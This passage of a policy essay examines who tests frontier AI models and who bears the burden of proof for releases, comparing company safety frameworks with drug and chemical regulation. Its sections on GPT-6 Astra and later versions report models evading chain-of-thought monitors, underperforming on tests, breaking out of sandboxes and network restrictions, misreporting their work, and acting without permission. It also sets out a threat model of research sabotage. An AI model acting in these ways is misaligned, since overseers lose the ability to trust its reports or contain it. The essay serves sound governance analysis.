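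A company would normally choose and pay an accredited auditor. The assurance level would determine much of the audit's scope, and the auditor would decide how to test. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might see a redacted version. The company could change auditors when a contract ended. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American listed companies, could remove a bad auditor's accreditation. The audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model.

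This design could start soon because it doesn't strictly require a law. Insurers or government buyers could insist on a certain level before they do business with a developer. But as long as the company picks and pays the auditor, the auditor still partly depends on the company. Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to this way of paying urgently need to be explored.

The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would not have to be very large. If six companies each needed six audits a year at $600,000 per audit, the total would be $21.6 million a year, or $3.6 million per company. These figures rest on a very uncertain estimate, but they suggest that money isn't the main obstacle for companies of this size.

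The fund could commission the evaluator, set her fee and promise to publish her findings whatever they were. However, it couldn't make a company give her access to its systems. The company would still control the scope of that access and could end it, unless a law or a binding agreement prevented this. If companies ran the fund, they would influence evaluations collectively rather than individually. An independent board would reduce that risk.

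Most evaluators now have no way to appeal when a company refuses them something. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes with auditors to arbitration, and the same idea could apply to any evaluator. Suppose our hospital tester asks for a model with reduced safeguards and the company refuses. The company would have to give its reasons in writing, name the danger and suggest an alternative. A small panel with technical experts and security clearance would then order the access with safeguards, accept the alternative, or let the refusal stand and have it recorded in her report.

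The panel would have to decide within days, because a ruling after three weeks would be useless in a four-week test. Companies should also be able to appeal, for example if an official demanded weights for a test that needed only a chat window. Appeals would not change who pays, and the company would still make the initial decisions on scope, publication and termination, but the panel could overrule them. This would probably cost less than any other reform discussed here, and it would require companies to state their security concerns specifically enough for others to check.

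| Arrangement | Who decides the scope? | Who pays? | Who controls publication? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | The company | The company, the evaluator or her donors | The company approves or redacts, depending on the contract | The company or the evaluator |
| Government control | An agency, within its legal powers | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The agency, within secrecy rules | The agency, subject to any court review |
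| Guaranteed access with independent selection | The law sets a minimum and the independent body can add to it | Companies, through the body | The evaluator, under fixed redaction rules | The independent body |
| Accredited auditors | The assurance level and the auditor | Usually the company | The auditor writes the report, and the public may get a redacted version | The company when the contract ends, or the body that accredits auditors |
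| Pooled funding | The fund proposes and the company can still refuse | All participating companies, through the fund | The evaluator, under her contract with the fund | The fund can stop paying and the company can stop access |
| Right of appeal | The company first, then the panel | Whoever paid before | The company's redactions stand unless the panel rejects them | The company, unless the panel overrules it |

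### Which arguments survive

The argument against letting a company choose its own tester is the strongest, because it doesn't assume that anyone will behave badly. The argument for penalizing companies that refuse testing also holds, since voluntary terms let a company avoid the tests it likes least. Neither argument requires a government to run the tests. An independent body could choose the evaluators, backed by enforceable law.

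A company's security concerns justify strict safeguards and a right to object, its knowledge justifies a right to explain and correct, and its need for speed justifies deadlines. None of these requires giving the company the final word. But if officials can punish a company without giving reasons and courts act too slowly to stop them, fear of political misuse would be a reasonable ground for keeping new powers over access away from the government, even if some evaluations were worse as a result. The protections in a testing law therefore matter as much as the access it grants.

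New evidence could change this balance. Nobody outside the companies knows how often deeper access would change an evaluator's conclusion about a closed model. If it seldom did, the case for compelling companies to open their weights to evaluators would be weak, though the case for independent selection of evaluators would remain. We also don't know whether companies have dropped evaluators over unfavorable results. Evidence that they had would make it hard to defend letting them decide when to drop one. If an evaluator's access led to the theft of a leading model despite good safeguards, companies would have a much better argument for keeping outsiders away from the weights.

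## How companies have set the burden of proof for their own releases

Even when external evaluators have all the access they want, the company decides whether to release a model. It weighs their findings alongside its own, usually under a safety framework, a document in which it defines what would make a model too dangerous to use without more protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that these frameworks specify when a company will test its models and under what conditions it will halt development or release.

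### Thresholds, tests and doubt

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must not release it until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

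The company then tests whether the model has the ability. The test produces a score, but the threshold is described in words, so somebody has to judge whether the score shows that the model has reached it. The framework therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results.

In the Illinois example, the model scored 48 on a biology test with a limit of 60. Suppose the company thinks a skilled user could add up to 15 points with better prompts and tools. If the rule is to act once danger is shown, the company does nothing, because 48 is below 60. If the rule is to act unless danger can be ruled out, the company must treat the model as dangerous, because a skilled user might raise the score to 63.

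But "act" usually means adding safeguards, and seldom cancelling the release. The company must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Even a company that is very cautious about whether a model is dangerous can be much less cautious about whether its safeguards will work.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic faced this kind of doubt in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, participants with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

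A good plan is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer made the final decision. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

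OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Its system card says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the agent as High as a precaution and released it with the safeguards required at that level.

Both companies took a precautionary approach, requiring evidence that their model was harmless. When they could not show this, they released the model with more protection, and each company decided for itself that the protection was sufficient.

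Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item, that by December 2025 the company was going further and planning as though any new model could pose a high risk. One advantage is that OpenAI no longer gains anything by arguing that a worrying score falls just below the High threshold. But if every new model counts as High, the label reveals little about any one of them, and safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

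### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had also promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that testing had often left it unable either to show that a model was dangerous or to make a strong case that the risk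 was low. The new policy relies more on openness, and Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

Chris Painter of METR told Time that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold with a fixed consequence at least provides such a moment. The condition about competitors is also a problem, because competitors are likely to be close behind when a pause would set a developer back the most. If every leading developer adopted the same condition, perhaps none would ever have to pause.

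Anthropic's argument is stronger than it may look, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false comfort, and one company's pause does little if its rivals release equally dangerous models a month later. Two months after changing its policy, Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but it did so by choice. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, while the new one lets it report the problem, weigh it against the competition and continue.

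### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

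Because Critical applies to development as well as release, doubt was enough to interrupt work on Astra. OpenAI paused internal activities with the model until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

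One of the new controls places a small precautionary burden of proof on staff. When monitoring raises an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

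On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

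Having settled whether Astra was dangerous, OpenAI still had to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began the release two days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got Astra first and other paying customers later, while users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. The doubt in August led to delay and extra safeguards, and the finding in September led to a restricted release.

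The word "sufficiently" gives OpenAI wide discretion, because the framework sets no numerical limit on how often the safeguards may fail. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals within eight attempts. The attacker would still face filters, monitoring and the risk of losing their account, so this doesn't show that Astra was unsafe to release. But the release decision depended on how well these safeguards worked together, which is much harder to measure than refusals.

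OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. That is encouraging if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

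OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, says that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors often rely on. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on a test without being caught.

Sandbagging could not have reduced the safeguards required for Astra in the cyber category, because OpenAI had already put the model at the highest level. This is a good argument for acting early when a model's abilities are in doubt. But sandbagging could hide an ability in a category where the company relies on a low score, such as biology.

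### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

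This time the tests had found the problem, so OpenAI had less doubt to resolve. OpenAI judged the result and held the model back, though it hoped to use the same base model for later versions. Jain explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor, and did not say the model had crossed a new danger threshold.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a company can rule against its own product, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so when it had much to lose. Customers already had a strong new model in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman told CNBC that cancelling was part of the normal course of business because GPT-6.1 would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety risk. It would be harder for a company to cancel a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted.

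### Building a safety case

A model can pass every test on a company's list even if nobody has explained why those tests are enough. A safety case has to include that explanation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases.

Our hospital tester's work can supply a small one. Suppose her reduced-safeguard model produced a sound plan for breaking into the network and failed only because of a badly configured tool. The company can't honestly argue that the model is too weak to help an attacker, so it has to argue that the safeguards will hold. It might claim that "for the next six months, customers who use this model through our own service will get no meaningful help in breaking into hospital networks."

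The claim names the users, the setting, the period and the harm, which makes it possible to test. The company then breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection it must survive |
|---|---|---|
| We know how much the model could help without safeguards | A month of tests on a reduced-safeguard model, including fine-tuning | The model may have underperformed on purpose, or the testers may have lacked an attacker's skill |
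| The refusals and filters stop determined attackers | Attempts by outside experts to get past them | Real attackers have more time and can share a method that works |
| The safeguards run for every customer | Settings, logs and a list of exceptions | Someone may steal the account of a customer with fewer restrictions |
| If an attacker gets through, we will notice and cut him off in time | Drills with realistic attacks, with response times | The attack may be over before anyone responds, or look like ordinary security work |

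The company must also show how the sub-claims combine. Suppose the filters and monitoring each miss one attack in ten when tested separately. If they fail independently, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But an attacker who disguises a request as a hospital's own security test might fool both at once. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the filters also gets past monitoring, so one in ten succeeds. A safety case that multiplies the two rates without evidence of independence could therefore understate the success rate of attacks by a factor of ten.

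The argument could fail even if all four sub-claims were true, because the claim covers only customers, not a thief who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The company would need a separate case for theft. Someone has to look for what the case omits as well as check what it includes.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, but this definition doesn't specify the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. A company that sets the limit after seeing the results can always choose one that its model meets. The 2026 paper finds that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs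 from established frameworks or may even undermine them.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour can emerge at each level of ability.

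The proposal moves the burden of proof from release to training. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do harm well before its release, but companies' legal duties mostly concern later stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models it has released and in some cases to models it uses internally.

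Before a run, the developer would have to show that its training doesn't reward bad behaviour, that the model can't get out of its test environment and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. Some of the details answer objections that any safety case about training would face:

- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which a run may not go ahead.
- The automated graders that score a model during training should not see its chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
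- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can later edit.

These come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which adds that the guidelines do not cover internal use or public release.

Several senior managers, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. That should help, because a manager rewarded only for a fast run has good reason to accept a weak case.

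Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that it relies on enumerating risks, presumably because a model may find one that nobody listed. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when safeguards stop it. This last change seems especially useful, because a company that counts only successful attempts doesn't learn from the ones it stopped.

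### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them got around its network restrictions, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

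OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's alignment. It also tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The evidence about the model itself was less reassuring. In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted what the model refuses.

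GPT-6.2's omission of obstacles sounds much like the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1's rejection. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, and it also exceeded its authority. But OpenAI decided how much misreporting was too much, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's threat model includes a research agent that alters test results, plants flaws in research software or misleads researchers about its experiments. Such sabotage would cause no immediate harm and might look like ordinary work, but it could corrupt the evidence in the next model's safety case. OpenAI added monitoring and strengthened containment before releasing the model.

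### The company as judge

In every decision described here, the company itself judged whether it had met the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's framework, an advisory group of its own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who make the final decision are also responsible for the release schedule.

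That schedule seems to have mattered in 2026. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. The people who wanted to meet the deadline also decided how seriously to take the warning, though we can't know whether more security measures would have prevented the break-in.

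Outside tests don't remove the problem, because the company decides what to do when testers disagree. OpenAI found little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in its own biology tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio's results were mixed. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed. OpenAI rated the model High for biology, one level below Critical, and said it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. The High rating may be right, but if the rule is to act unless danger can be ruled out, an unexplained disagreement like this should count against the company until somebody resolves it.

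Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz isn't sure the lawsuit has merit. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a common standards body by early 2027. This would make it harder for one company to quietly lower its standard, but the companies would still be writing the standards.

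OpenAI's safety staff may currently have more power over training than over release. The company's September guidelines would let the head of safety veto a training run. Its April 2025 framework, however, lets leadership reject the safety advisers' recommendation on releasing a finished model, and in November OpenAI said only that such decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

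## Drugs and chemicals: two older answers to who must prove safety

OpenAI and Anthropic judge the evidence for their own releases. American drug makers also run and pay for the tests on their own products, but they can't sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the results. For 40 years, American chemical companies operated under nearly the opposite rule, which left the government to find out whether a substance was dangerous. The drug rule produced far more evidence, but economists have argued over its drawbacks since the 1970s.

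### How drug makers came to need approval

A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, 2013). But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 at most, the company could start selling.

Merrell applied under this law to sell thalidomide, a tranquilliser already on the market in Europe. Frances Oldham Kelsey, an FDA official, didn't trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more. Merrell withdrew its application after it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, according to Global Health NOW. The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because Kelsey objected in time. The law did less to control drugs before they were sold. Some American doctors had already received thalidomide for experimental use, which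 the government regulated only lightly, according to the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973).

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. The agency's failure to object no longer counted as approval. Companies also had to prove, with well-controlled clinical studies, that the drug worked. The FDA gained control over clinical trials and could order changes to a trial or stop it. Congress also told the agency to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. According to the FDA, thousands of prescription drug items have left the market or had their labels changed since 1962.

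### Who runs the trials and who sees them

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how drug approval works now. The company first tests a drug on animals. It must register the drug with the FDA before testing it on people, first on a few for basic toxicity and then on patients for safety and effectiveness. The FDA follows the human trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The company pays for the experiments, which cost far more than the FDA's decision, and submits the results in a massive dossier. The FDA also inspects factories, and after approval it can demand more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

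Before approval, a company has an incentive to complete its trials because it can't sell the drug without them. After approval, that incentive weakens. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies of those drugs, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of the commitments, or 31 per cent. Some studies may take longer than five years, but a regulator that allows a product to be sold before all the evidence is in should expect delays in getting the rest.

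The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) relays an argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It adds that rich technology firms can treat fines as a business expense, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug. Drug companies also need approval for their next product, so they have good reason to maintain a good relationship with the regulator. AI developers, who release major models every few months, would have to seek approval far more often.

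### What the 1962 rule cost

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen without the new law, he fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. Projected forward, the model gave about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. A rough comparison with Britain also shows a decline. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

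Peltzman tried to find out whether the 25 drugs lost each year would have been useful, since losing useless drugs would matter little. He went through the American Medical Association's drug evaluations and deliberately counted as waste every drug whose value they put in doubt, either because it might not work or because a cheaper drug seemed to do as well. This gave 16 of the 80 drugs reviewed from 1960–62, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. At 1970 sales levels, the annual waste fell from $17.3 million to $3.4 million. He considered this saving small beside the value of the effective drugs that never appeared, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

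The share of doubtful drugs fell by half, which is what Congress wanted. But Peltzman found that the drop was just short of statistical significance, and concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs without improving the mix.

A larger limitation is that the paper leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman discussed in a longer study, so it does not count any injuries the 1962 law prevented. It also measures the cost of tightening a rule that already required proof of safety. Citing Peltzman against making AI developers prove safety stretches his result. Much of the loss he measured came from a law that mainly added a requirement to prove that drugs work, and none of the main AI proposals includes a similar requirement.

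The study was poorly received, including at a hostile Senate hearing. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that the FDA then began to concede that a "drug lag" existed. According to the Cato Institute, by 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. The law probably doesn't explain all of the increase in cost and time.

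Later evidence supports the point that delay can be harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But those vaccines still needed approval, so the finding supports faster approval rather than removing the requirement. The harms that approval prevents are harder to count because nobody can identify the patients a rejected drug would have injured.

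### Chemicals: proof before data

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority to regulate industrial chemicals. The EPA could make a company test a chemical already in use only after showing, from existing information on risk or on production and exposure, that the test was warranted. Companies had to submit new chemicals for review, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that companies generally didn't have to test the chemicals first.

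The law led to little testing and few restrictions. In its first 15 years, the EPA received test results for 22 chemicals, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991). By 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when its reviews began in 1979, GAO reported. Over more than three decades, the agency restricted five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals. It also tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known cause of lung cancer, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1991 for lack of "substantial evidence". GAO reported in 2009 that the European Union and several other countries had largely banned asbestos.

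The law gave companies little reason to test their chemicals, because the results might give the EPA evidence for restricting them and companies could keep selling without testing.

The EPA got more through a voluntary programme, in which companies agreed to supply test data on most of about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts. Voluntary access can evidently produce a lot of information. But companies offered nothing on more than 200 of those chemicals, and the EPA couldn't easily find out whether these were the most harmful. Even with good data, it had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before it could act.

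Europe reversed the burden in 2006 with a regulation called REACH, whose principle is "no data, no market". GAO compared the two laws in 2007 and found that the American one generally required the EPA to show unreasonable risk, while the European one required companies to ensure that their chemicals did no harm. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by 2018, when the last deadline for existing chemicals passed. Registration shows that a company has supplied data, not that the chemical is safe. European regulators still have to make the case for most restrictions, though they can start from the company's data.

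Congress changed the burden of proof in the American law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must reach a decision on each new chemical before the company can sell it. But the EPA has missed many of its new deadlines, partly because it planned poorly for the staff it needed to review the evidence (Bergeson & Campbell, *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA’s Missed TSCA Deadlines*, 2023).

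Under the old law, the EPA needed some evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could get the data to prove it. An AI regulator in that position would be like the hospital tester having to show that the model could plan an attack before she could get the reduced-safeguard version she needed to find out. A right of access would help the regulator get data but would not remove the burden of proof, and the asbestos ruling shows that a regulator can lose even when the danger is well known.

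### How well the comparison fits AI

Supporters of drug-style approval think it suits AI well. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that frontier developers build models in standard stages that match an approval system's checkpoints, and that they share little safety information because almost nothing requires them to. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, uses drug trials as an example of independent verification. The example is imperfect because drug companies run their own trials. The FDA's strength comes from seeing those trials as they happen and being able to say no.

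Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so results from thousands of patients are evidence about one product. A model can change after release through fine-tuning or new tools, and each change may alter its risk. A regulator would have to decide which changes make the model a new product. Requiring approval for every update would create an endless queue. But if no updates needed approval, a developer could get a weaker version approved and strengthen it later.

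A model also has many uses. The FDA checks a drug against the maker's claims for it, and researchers already know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Frontier AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Testing for a list of named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, is manageable but misses whatever isn't on the list. Chemicals may be the better comparison, because one solvent can end up in paint, glue and cleaning fluid, and regulators have had to deal with that range of uses.

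Copying is a harder problem. A drug that fails its trials does little harm sitting on a shelf, but somebody can steal a model's weights, and if the developer publishes them, they can't be recalled. This strengthens the case for checking such a model before release, but it also makes the rule harder to enforce against anyone who modifies a copy at home. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect large training runs by the computing power they use. That would help with new frontier models, but much less with changes to existing models that need little computing power.

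Finally, a model may be dangerous before anyone sells it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that host them. Drug law offers a useful precedent. After thalidomide, Congress tightened control over experimental use as well as sales, and a company now needs clearance before it gives a drug to the first volunteer. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission before a developer deploys a new model on its own systems.

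Even a well-designed agency would struggle with the tests, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Staffing is also a problem. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing close to that exists for AI. They don't think these problems prove that approval can't work. The FDA's own standards developed over time, alongside the science of drug testing.

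### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026 the White House seemed ready to require proof of safety before AI models were released. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should come out after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. But the executive order that followed in June was voluntary and ruled out licensing. In July the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

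Others have since filled the gap with plans that differ mostly in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | What would stop a release | If the reviewer does nothing | Closest older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (July), in its compulsory stage | Failure to pass the body's tests | Apparently no release, since the model must pass first | Drugs after 1962, with an industry-funded reviewer |
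| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Lack of approval from a new federal department | No release | Drugs after 1962 |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal judge's order, based on imminent danger | The release goes ahead | Chemicals after 1976, but with much better access to evidence |
| American AI Security Act (November) | Recommendations from the National Security Agency (NSA) that the developer hasn't carried out | The release goes ahead after the deadline | Drugs after 1938 |

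Hassabis wants a body funded by the companies and backed by the government, with a majority of independent experts on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the American market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

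Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a bill that goes well beyond drug law. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, broadly a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It would regulate other advanced models much as the 1962 rule regulates drugs. Companies would need a government department's authorisation to develop them and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

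Under a narrower bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, developers would give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans, before a first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed NSA would approve models by default, and the EPA's record since 2016 suggests that agencies do miss deadlines.

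Anthropic's draft is harder to reconcile with what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says. In June he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety" (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Under the draft, officials would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The model would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. A model could fall well short of high safety standards without officials being able to prove such a danger.

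According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represents the framework the company has promoted since June and that it lets the government block dangerous deployments. The bill would also require testing and independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government would therefore know far more than the EPA did, but it would still have to win in court.

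Some senators have discussed a milder proposal that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). None of these proposals had become law by late November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for frontier-model rules in both parties, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

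### Objections to an approval agency

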